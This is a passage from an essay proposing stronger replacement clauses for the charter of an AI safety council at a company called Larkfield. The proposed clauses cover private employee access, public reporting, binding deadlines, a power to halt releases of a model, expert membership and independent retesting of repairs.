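5. "Members may interview employees whom the legal department approves" becomes "Any employee may speak to the council privately. Larkfield publishes the rules on what employees may share and may not punish anyone who follows them." Managers could no longer find out who had raised a concern by looking at the interview requests.

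6. "Larkfield may publish a summary of the council's work" becomes "The council publishes a report every quarter and gives the directors a complete copy. Larkfield may correct errors and remove trade secrets or security details, and the council marks each removal that affects a conclusion." This would prevent Larkfield from publishing only the praise.

7. "Larkfield carefully considers all advice" becomes "Within 60 days, a named executive publicly accepts or rejects each recommendation, with reasons and a deadline. A repair is complete when the council has tested it." Larkfield could not declare a repair finished because it had bought some software.

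8. "The council's advice is not binding" becomes "If Larkfield rejects an urgent recommendation or misses its deadline, it stops using and releasing the affected model until the independent directors vote to continue and publish their reasons." Managers could not launch first and promise to fix the problem later. Larkfield would have to put this clause in an agreement with a regulator or attorney general, because otherwise it could simply rewrite the charter.

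9. "Members are distinguished leaders from many fields" becomes "At least half the members have technical experience in AI safety or security, one has managed safety in another hazardous industry, and the council hires its own staff." This would keep Larkfield from filling the council with famous people who can't tell whether an engineer's answer makes sense.

10. "The council serves for one year, which Larkfield may renew" becomes "Members serve a single term of four years. The council closes only after an outside evaluator confirms that its urgent recommendations are complete." Members would have no reappointment to protect, and Larkfield could not finish the job by waiting.

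11. The missing clause becomes "Two years after the council closes, an evaluator whom Larkfield did not choose retests a random sample of the repairs and publishes the results." Without it, alarms and monitors could fall out of use as soon as the council left.

The new charter would slow some launches, sometimes because the council was wrong, and Larkfield would probably resist it. If the company would accept only three of the changes, the best would probably be wider access, private contact with employees and an enforceable power to stop a dangerous model. A council with those powers could find a serious problem and make it hard to ignore, even if Larkfield still chose and paid its members.
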